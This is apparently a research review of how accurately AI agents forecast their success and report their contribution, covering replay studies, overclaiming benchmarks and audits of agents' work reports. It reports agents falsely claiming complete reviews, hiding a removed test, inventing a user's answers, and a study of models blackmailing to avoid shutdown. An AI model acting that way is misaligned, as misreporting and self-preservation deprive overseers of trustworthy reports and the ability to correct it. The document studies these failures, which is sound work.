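In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked what such labels identify. They restarted a coding agent from many points along 47 of its failed runs and measured its chance of success from each point. That chance starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero, so the drops between steps add up to the whole loss. Each drop compares a step with the agent's own usual behaviour, as the advantage does. They used an average of 331 continuations per run.

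In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent lost its chance of success gradually, with no single drop making up half the loss. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it.

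Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the same 47 runs. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. Noise in the replays accounts for some of this low score. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time, so even a perfect reader would have matched it in roughly that share of runs. More tellingly, the agent's chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested directly. Sixteen continuations on each side of a step can miss a drop of 10 points, but only four of the steps showed a drop of 20 points or more. A human reader's labels were not clearly better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 tested.

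The models' labels were also a poor guide to when to restart. Restarting at points chosen from the replays raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the labels lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. Part of that drop occurred because the two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Those marks may be correct, since an agent can make a mistake and still succeed, but a controller that restarts every marked run discards successful ones.

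A model can be good at repairing a run without finding where the run went wrong. For example, if an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can save the run. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to name a step in each failed run and supply one replacement action. Grok 4.7 raised the agent's success rate the most, by 51 points over the control, and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised it the least, by 32, though no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. An overseer can use such a diagnosis to decide which action to change, but it is weaker evidence about which action was to blame.

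### An agent's own account

Most of this research concerns failures, and success may be harder to explain. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled small models' solutions to mathematics problems 50 times from each step. In one solution, two steps began by raising the possibility of an error. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final, correct answer, while the second raised that chance from 52% to 94%. Other models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the highest accuracy that measurement noise allowed. A model trained to identify these steps came close to that limit for wrong answers but reached only a small part of it for correct ones.

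The reasons a model gives for its own actions can fail the same test. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined scenarios in which models appear to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down or replaced, and write about self-preservation as they decide. Deleting a self-preservation sentence proves little, because the model may write it again later, so the study also measured whether the sentence's effect survived this repetition. It reports that these sentences had a negligible effect on the decision. The test examines what led the model to act, but doesn't measure what the action achieved.

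Apparently nobody has yet asked an agent which of its own actions mattered and then replayed the run to check. The data from *ReplayRCA* come close. Claude Haiku 5.5 produced 11 of the 62 failed runs and GPT-6 Luna produced 10. Both models diagnosed all 62, so each diagnosed some of its own failures, but the prompt attributed them to "an AI agent". Repeating those diagnoses with the runs labelled as the model's own would test for actor-observer asymmetry, and the replays would show which answer was better.

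## Agents' estimates of their success and contribution, checked against results

Researchers have tested agents' forecasts of their own success far more often than their claims about influence. Getting a forecast takes one question, while replaying a run to check influence can take hundreds of continuations. Most of the success forecasts turn out too high.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

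Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding software problems. They asked for the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after the model had finished its patch (its changes to the code). The assessor was always a separate session of the model that did the work. These are the average estimates, calculated from the published gaps where the paper gives only those:

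| Model | Before the work | Reviewing the finished patch | Looking for faults in the patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

There is no sign that agents predicted their success better with the finished patch in view than before starting work, although the patch should have made the result easier to predict. Kaddour and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would score 0.5. The figure fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With 100 tasks, drops of this size could be chance.

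Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes an assessor more confident. One task involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The assessor that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option without looking it up. The assessor that saw the patch found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The assessors had read-only access to keep them from seeing test results, so they could not run the code. An assessor that could run it might do better.

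Agents' estimates of their success fell during a run by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger in the runs that succeeded.

A separate session made each assessment, so these numbers measure a model's confidence in patches the same model wrote, without any memory of writing them. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches did succeed more often across the 100 tasks, so the overconfidence doesn't seem to come from models favoring their own work.

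### What looking for faults changes

With the fault-finding prompt, the assessor had to search for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch would work. In one task, a patch that added a field to a library catalogue's default list also failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The fault-finding assessor noticed that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

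Across all tasks the prompt lowered estimates by 12 to 15 points, but lower estimates can reflect either better judgement or general pessimism. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed, so a developer could get the same benefit by subtracting a constant from every estimate, at less than half the cost. Gemini's fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Finding real faults would produce this pattern, but neither difference is statistically reliable.

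Newer models also differ more in how strict they are than in how well they tell correct work from wrong. In a comparison of AI reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 92% of correct work and 77% of wrong work, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 42% and 40%. Astra let far fewer mistakes through, but its verdicts barely depended on whether the work was correct.

### Forecasts by newer models

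Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, overestimated its chance by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, and two models with nine billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. For one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

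*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which agents rebuilt programs from compiled copies, without seeing the official tests, and estimated their own scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points, but it scored 96.8% on average, which left almost no room to overestimate. On one task, Sol and Opus 5 both estimated about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

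The widest gap between forecasts and results comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that turned out to be well-posed and still open, its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (about 10%).

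Part of the gap comes from how the list was made. A model that picks the problems it rates itself most likely to solve will include many whose chances it has overestimated, just as the best of ten test scores usually overstates ability. The forecasts were still useful for choosing which conjectures to try, since the model solved 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70. But several solutions relied on the same argument, so the nine successes are weaker evidence for the ranking than they seem.

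### Perfect forecasts without any influence

Suppose a hosting company announces when each outage will end, and restarting a service does nothing. An agent that reads the announcements can estimate a 100% chance of recovery within ten minutes for every service that will be back by then, and 0% for the rest. Its estimates will always be right, even though it has no influence on when the services recover.

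To estimate its influence, an agent needs two forecasts, one for acting and one for the baseline. Here are two agents that forecast the restarts from the first example:

| | Recovery with a restart | Recovery without one | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 72% | 60% | +12 points |
| Agent A's forecasts | 72% | 30% | +42 points |
| Agent B's forecasts | 92% | 80% | +12 points |

Agent A would pass a test of success forecasts and agent B would fail it, although only B correctly estimates how much a restart changes the chance of success.

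In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, an agent's chance of success equals its influence if the baseline is doing nothing, since software bugs don't fix themselves. An agent that overestimates its success by 38 points then overestimates its influence by 38 points. The two can differ if the baseline is another agent. Gemini succeeded in 22% of tasks and GPT in 35%, so giving a task to Gemini instead of GPT lowered the chance of success by 13 points. No forecast in the study covers that comparison. Success and influence can also differ for the conjectures. Other people's work settled three more of the 87 after GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had made its forecasts. If the model had also solved those three, it would have been right to count them as successes, but they would have been settled without it.

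Training can improve an agent's forecasts without teaching it anything about its influence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent rewarded for accurate forecasts in a text-based household simulation learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. It could do this just by recognizing hard tasks. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) measures something closer to influence by asking the agent, at each step, how confident it is that its action moves the task forward. But Matsnev scores those answers by whether the whole run succeeded, and a failed run can include useful steps.

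### Steps that changed nothing

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' judgements about single steps against the true state kept by a simulator. Eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each carried out 100 tasks in simulated homes. After every step, the agent reported whether the step had made progress, changed nothing or undone something, and how sure it was. In about half the runs, the simulator also interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding.

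All eight models recognised real progress fairly well. Their typical mistake was to report progress when nothing relevant had changed. One agent had to eat some bread, but picked up an aubergine and ate that. It reported both steps as progress, with 99% and 96% confidence. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71% of GPT-6 Luna's false reports of progress. The models also missed setbacks. After the simulator made DeepSeek's agent drop a mop that it needed, the agent reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

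False reports of progress affected the agents' expectations. When an agent falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its estimate of how much it would complete rose by 31 points on average, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27 points. Late in the runs, the models overestimated their completed work by 11 to 22 percentage points.

This is close to misjudged influence, but the simulator's answer key comes from comparing the room before and after each step, which measures the step's effect only if nothing else changes the room. In one type of interference, the simulator turns the lights back on when an agent that had turned them off tries to sit down. The answer key then counts something as undone, although sitting down did not undo it. Rerunning each step with the agent standing still would separate the agent's effect from the simulator's.

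### How much time did the AI save?

An estimate of time saved has a baseline built in, which makes it a claim about contribution. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 transcripts of people using Claude. For each one it estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI, and how long the user had spent with it. The saving is

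1 − (time with AI) / (time without AI)

Claude put the average task at about 90 minutes without AI and the average saving at about 80%.

Anthropic checked one half of this calculation by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks from their titles and descriptions. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded completion times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is good, given how little information Claude had. But doubling every estimate would not change the rank correlation, and Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate.

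The estimated saving is sensitive to such errors. If Claude estimates that a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, the saving is 80%. If a professional would really have needed only 45 minutes, the saving is 60%, and if the user then spends another 27 minutes checking and fixing the result, it is zero. Anthropic acknowledges that a transcript cannot show work done after the conversation ends. Claude formed its estimates in this study by reading about someone else's conversation, and there is no measured saving to compare them with.

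METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, applied the same measure to 5,305 coding sessions in which seven of its staff had used Claude (METR 2026). The judge this time was GPT-5, a model from a different company. It estimated that the work would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. GPT-5's figure was higher than the human estimate in most of the 34 cases that had one. Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up, and all gave lower figures than GPT-5.

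It is also misleading to count hours as saved when nobody would have spent them without AI. In a sample of eight code changes, a staff member would not have made three and a half of them without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. METR treats the results as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR had already measured AI's actual contribution to developers' work in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Most of those who used it worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

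The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. But it had increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They believed AI had sped them up even though they had themselves recorded how long each task took.

This belief came from people using the AI, and nobody asked the AI what it had contributed. METR (2025) considered its finding that people estimate the speed-up badly more robust than the slowdown itself, and later data support that caution about the slowdown. In a new trial that started in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, though both intervals include zero. The real savings are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR calls the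 new data only very weak evidence about the size of the gain. The new data don't compare developers' beliefs with measured results as the first trial did, so we don't know whether developers still misjudge the effect as badly.

People now claim larger gains from AI. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could look at published work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

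The trial's design could also test how accurately agents judge their own contribution, which none of these studies did. After each task with AI allowed, the experimenter could ask the agent how long the developer would have needed alone, then compare the average answer with the average time developers took on tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

### Who found the CRISPR-like system?

Credit for a discovery is harder to measure because a discovery happens only once. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN). It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

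Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the agents' result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If true, that rules out the most direct ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents, but it leaves open how much Anthropic's researchers guided the search. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story, covers the same dispute.

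The Shapley formula shows how much depends on the facts in dispute. Suppose we count only whether anyone finds the system, and accept that the Copenhagen team found it without help:

| What happened at Anthropic | Copenhagen team | Claude agents | Anthropic's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents needed only a general instruction | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The agents also needed the researchers' guidance | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
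| The search depended on the Copenhagen work | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agents' share ranges from half to nothing, although in every row they searched the databases and reported the system.

Choosing between the first two rows would require the instructions and messages the researchers sent, and a list of everything the agents proposed. If 950 agents returned hundreds of candidates and a biologist recognised the interesting one, the biologist's choice was part of the discovery. Anthropic could also repeat the search several times from a general instruction and count how often the agents find the system.

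Filling in the third row requires dated records of what the Copenhagen team shared with Claude. By itself, a matching result is weak evidence of copying, since two groups that search the same databases for similar patterns may well find the same thing. A better test would be to repeat the search with a model that finished training before the team first shared its work. If that model finds the system about as often as the original agents did, they probably didn't need Copenhagen's help. Anthropic could then still take credit for making the system public earlier, by however long the Copenhagen team would have taken to publish.

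## What working agents tell the people who oversee them

Few overseers can repeat a search or replay a run to find out what an agent contributed. Most read the agent's final report and use it to decide whether to accept the work. Several research teams have compared such reports with logs of what the agents did, mostly to check whether the agent did the work and whether it succeeded. An overseer has to know both before asking what caused the success.

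### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which 12 models reviewed collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each of five reviews 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of them. Every collection fit in the models' context, and the researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

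By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention that the review was incomplete (27.5%). The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each collection also contained between one and four planted defects. Here is how often the agents missed them:

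| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The false claim did not cause the misses, since agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, though many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But an overseer who reads an admission knows to look again. Opening every file did not guarantee a thorough review, since 17.8% of the runs that did so read less than half of the lines.

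In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues made six of the models hand parts of the review to subagents, which are separate sessions that report back to the main agent. More reviews were complete, but between 83% and 100% of each model's reports on the incomplete ones were misleading.

These rates are for demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so 80.4% is not an estimate of the rate for agents' work in general.

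### Short reports on long sessions

Even an honest report leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, and could compare the agent's final report with the log in 5,115 of them. On average, the report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

This is largely because the reports are short relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical report could hardly have mentioned more than 7% of the actions. Reports were almost as detailed in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code as in the rest (a difference of 1.6 percentage points), so an overseer can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign.

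Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but the measurement failed its validation check. They used a language model to judge the claims that simple matching rules could not place. When the researchers judged 99 of these by hand, they found support in the log for 36, while the model had accepted 66. Agreement was 0.185 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They therefore drew no conclusion from the estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. They kept the one-in-eleven figure, reasoning that a lenient judge would credit reports with too many actions rather than too few. This reasoning is broadly right, although the model also rejected seven claims that the researchers accepted.

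In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much readers miss because of such omissions. They generated 4,799 questions about the state of an agent's work on 37 software tasks and had a model answer them. The model scored 52.0% when it had read only the agent's reports and 92.7% when it had read the full record. In one task, the agent had discovered that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports did not explain this. In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, the gap was still 35 points at the end of the work.

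The tasks were not a random sample, and language models wrote the questions and did much of the grading. But the agent itself scored 93.6% when the researchers asked it the same questions, so an overseer could learn a lot by asking directly about failed attempts and remaining risks.

### Why the rates of false reports differ so much

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. The false claims they studied often accompanied real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version.

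*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 problems that developers had objected to in 20,574 sessions. Of these problems, 22.6% involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports much lower figures from the research organisation Transluce. A language model searched about 8,600 sessions for overselling, defined as giving a reasonable user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. It found severe cases in 1.8% of public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into production.

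| Study | What the percentage counts | Result | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% | How agents report on long reviews when the files they opened are known |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% | How common such claims are, serious or trivial, where the log is good enough to check them |
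| Tang and colleagues | Problems that involved an inaccurate report | 22.6% | What developers notice and object to |
| Zhang | Public sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% | How often a transcript alone proves a serious case |

The studies are not fully independent, because their data overlap. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Yang and colleagues, and Zhang all used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to log them, and Tang and colleagues used it for part of their data. The 37.2% and 1.8% figures therefore come from much the same agents, and most of the difference between them must be due to what the researchers counted.

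### What the laboratories measure

AI companies now run their own tests for false reports and publish some results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. For the card on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time.

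In OverclaimBench, however, 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete reviews came with a misleading report. One possible reason is that a failing test leaves an error message in the session, but there is no such sign of an unopened file. A model could have learned to report the failures it sees without learning to check for work it skipped. The GPT-5.6 results fit this explanation too. As Smyth and colleagues point out, OpenAI had earlier reduced false claims in its model o3 by rewarding it for admitting that a task was impossible, but 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews still came with a misleading report.

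Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI examined in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest rate shown for any of these behaviours was about a quarter of a percent of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. An earlier OpenAI review, described in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, found deception and concealed uncertainty each in less than 1% of internal coding traffic.

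None of these figures measures whether agents are right about what their actions caused. The closest is a finding in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the card describes Mythos 5 presenting guesses as facts during everyday use at Anthropic. Yang and colleagues note that under existing guidance, agents are already asked to report the commands they ran and the results. Such reports don't cover what difference the agent's actions made.

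### True in every line

An agent might report, "The service stopped responding at 14:02. I restarted it at 14:05. It has answered every request since 14:07." Every line may be true, in which case a checker that compares the report with the log will find no errors, but most readers will conclude that the restart ended the outage. At the recovery rates used at the start, five in six such recoveries would have happened without the restart.

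Yang and colleagues built such a checker. On their test reports, it found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. It can flag a causal claim that goes beyond the evidence, but it can seldom determine whether the claim is true.

They also provide the best evidence that agents overstate causes. They classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 25 of these, the agent had presented a possible cause as an established one. In another 56, the agent had treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked.

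In one of the 25, an audio program played no sound, and the agent reported that one component produced a stream that "doesn't carry audio data". A later version bypassed the whole audio-processing chain and worked. That showed the fault was somewhere in the chain, but not that it was in that component. The agent could have tested its explanation by replacing only that component.

These cases don't show how common the mistake is, because the collection includes only mistakes that a user noticed. Users have little reason to question an agent's explanation when its fix seems to have worked, so a case where the agent wrongly took credit for a success is probably less likely to appear than one where it misdiagnosed a fault that persisted.

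### Error or deception?

An agent makes an error when it believes a false statement, and deceives when it knows the truth but still gives the reader a false impression. OverclaimBench deliberately doesn't distinguish between the two. It counts any report that conflicts with the agent's own record, even though the agent may have lost track of which files it opened or trusted a subagent that claimed to have read them.

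A researcher could test whether an agent had lost track of which files it had opened by copying the session just before the final report and asking the copy which files it had not opened. Xu and colleagues questioned their agent through copies like this. If the copy lists the unopened files correctly while the original claims a complete review, forgetting is a poor explanation. The agent could still have been careless, because an agent can know something when asked and fail to consider it when writing.

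An agent's written reasoning sometimes provides more direct evidence. In one of Zhang's cases, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the integration tests were "Converted". The version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* on the forum LessWrong describes another case, in which an agent had to interview a user and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. After each one, the agent named in its reasoning a choice the user had supposedly made, and it saved these choices as the user's decisions.

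Nothing in that reasoning suggests that the agent knew it was inventing answers. Transluce's rules still classify the case as severe because the agent had no basis for what it wrote. This is sensible for measuring harm to users, but it means the 1.8% is not a rate of deception.

The mistakes also tend to go in one direction. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, all nine reports that conflicted with the record claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. Random errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but either optimism or deception could. Varying the incentives would help distinguish the two. Suppose an agent claims less when it expects the overseer to read the log than when it doesn't, but copies of the agent from both sessions give the same correct answers about what it did.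 Optimism would then no longer explain the difference in its claims.

Models can state what they know to be false. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 does so more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asks for it, although the company's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. Researchers may also find evidence of knowing falsehood inside the model. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed none. To use such signs to check agents' reports, researchers would need to show that they appear when a model knowingly writes a false report and not when it is mistaken.

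Deception about causes is harder to establish because the log does not record what caused the outcome. Overseers can instead compare the report with the agent's own estimates. Suppose a copy of the agent puts the chance of recovery at 72% with a restart and 60% without one. If the original reports that the restart fixed the outage, it is claiming more than it believes. If the copy puts the chance without a restart at 5%, a false report is probably an honest mistake.

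### What a causal claim should include

No study seems to have tested a reporting format for causal claims, so what follows is an inference from the evidence. A report that claims influence should state:

- the baseline;
- how many things it tried, including the ones that failed;
- what else changed at about the same time;
- whether it tested the effect, and what the test found.

Here is an invented report that includes none of this:

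> The checkout test was failing because the database connection timed out. I added a retry, which fixed it. The test passes now.

The same work might look like this in the fuller form:

> The checkout test passed after I added a retry to the database connection. I had already tried a longer timeout and then clearing the cache, but the test failed both times. I then ran the test 40 times with the retry and 40 times without it, alternating between the two. It passed 31 times with the retry and 20 times without. Someone updated the payment library this morning, before all of these runs. The retry seems to help, but the test still fails more than one time in five, and I don't know why. I've attached the logs of all 80 runs.

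The number of attempts matters because this test passes half the time without any fix, so an agent that tries three useless changes has an 87.5% chance of seeing at least one pass. The 80 runs are much better evidence. They put the improvement at about 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20. They also show that the fault is still there, which was not clear from the first report.

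Often the agent can't test whether its action caused the outcome, because the outage is over or the email has gone out. It should then say that it did not test the effect, and give the usual rate of success without the action if it knows it. An overseer who needs a firmer answer can replay the run.

### What this would cost

The fuller report is more than four times as long as the first, and overseers who already skim reports may skim longer ones even more. Xu and colleagues found that reports can be made more informative without making them longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, readers answered 8 percentage points more questions correctly. Large gains needed more text. Readers scored 52% when an ordinary summary of about 1,600 characters was added to the earlier reports, and 69% when the added summary was about 5,700 characters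 and targeted the usual gaps. It would make sense to require the fuller report only when someone will act on the causal claim, for example by adopting the same fix elsewhere.

Agents might also invent the comparison if every report must name a baseline. The agent with sixteen empty replies had no information to put in its form and made some up. The report form should therefore accept "not tested" as a complete answer, and each number should link to the runs it came from.

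Penalising false claims can also push agents towards saying less. In OverclaimBench, Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in 66% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. A grader that counted only false statements would rank it as the most honest of the 12 models. Yang and colleagues suggest checking that graders score an accurate report above both an overstated and an overly hedged report of the same work.

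Finally, an agent that learns to write "this might have happened anyway" about its successes can write the same about the damage it does. In Transluce's sessions, agents that left out failing tests often claimed that the failures predated their changes, but they seldom checked. The same rule should therefore apply to harm. An agent that blames chance or an earlier fault should have to test that claim, in this case by running the failing tests on the code as it was before its changes.
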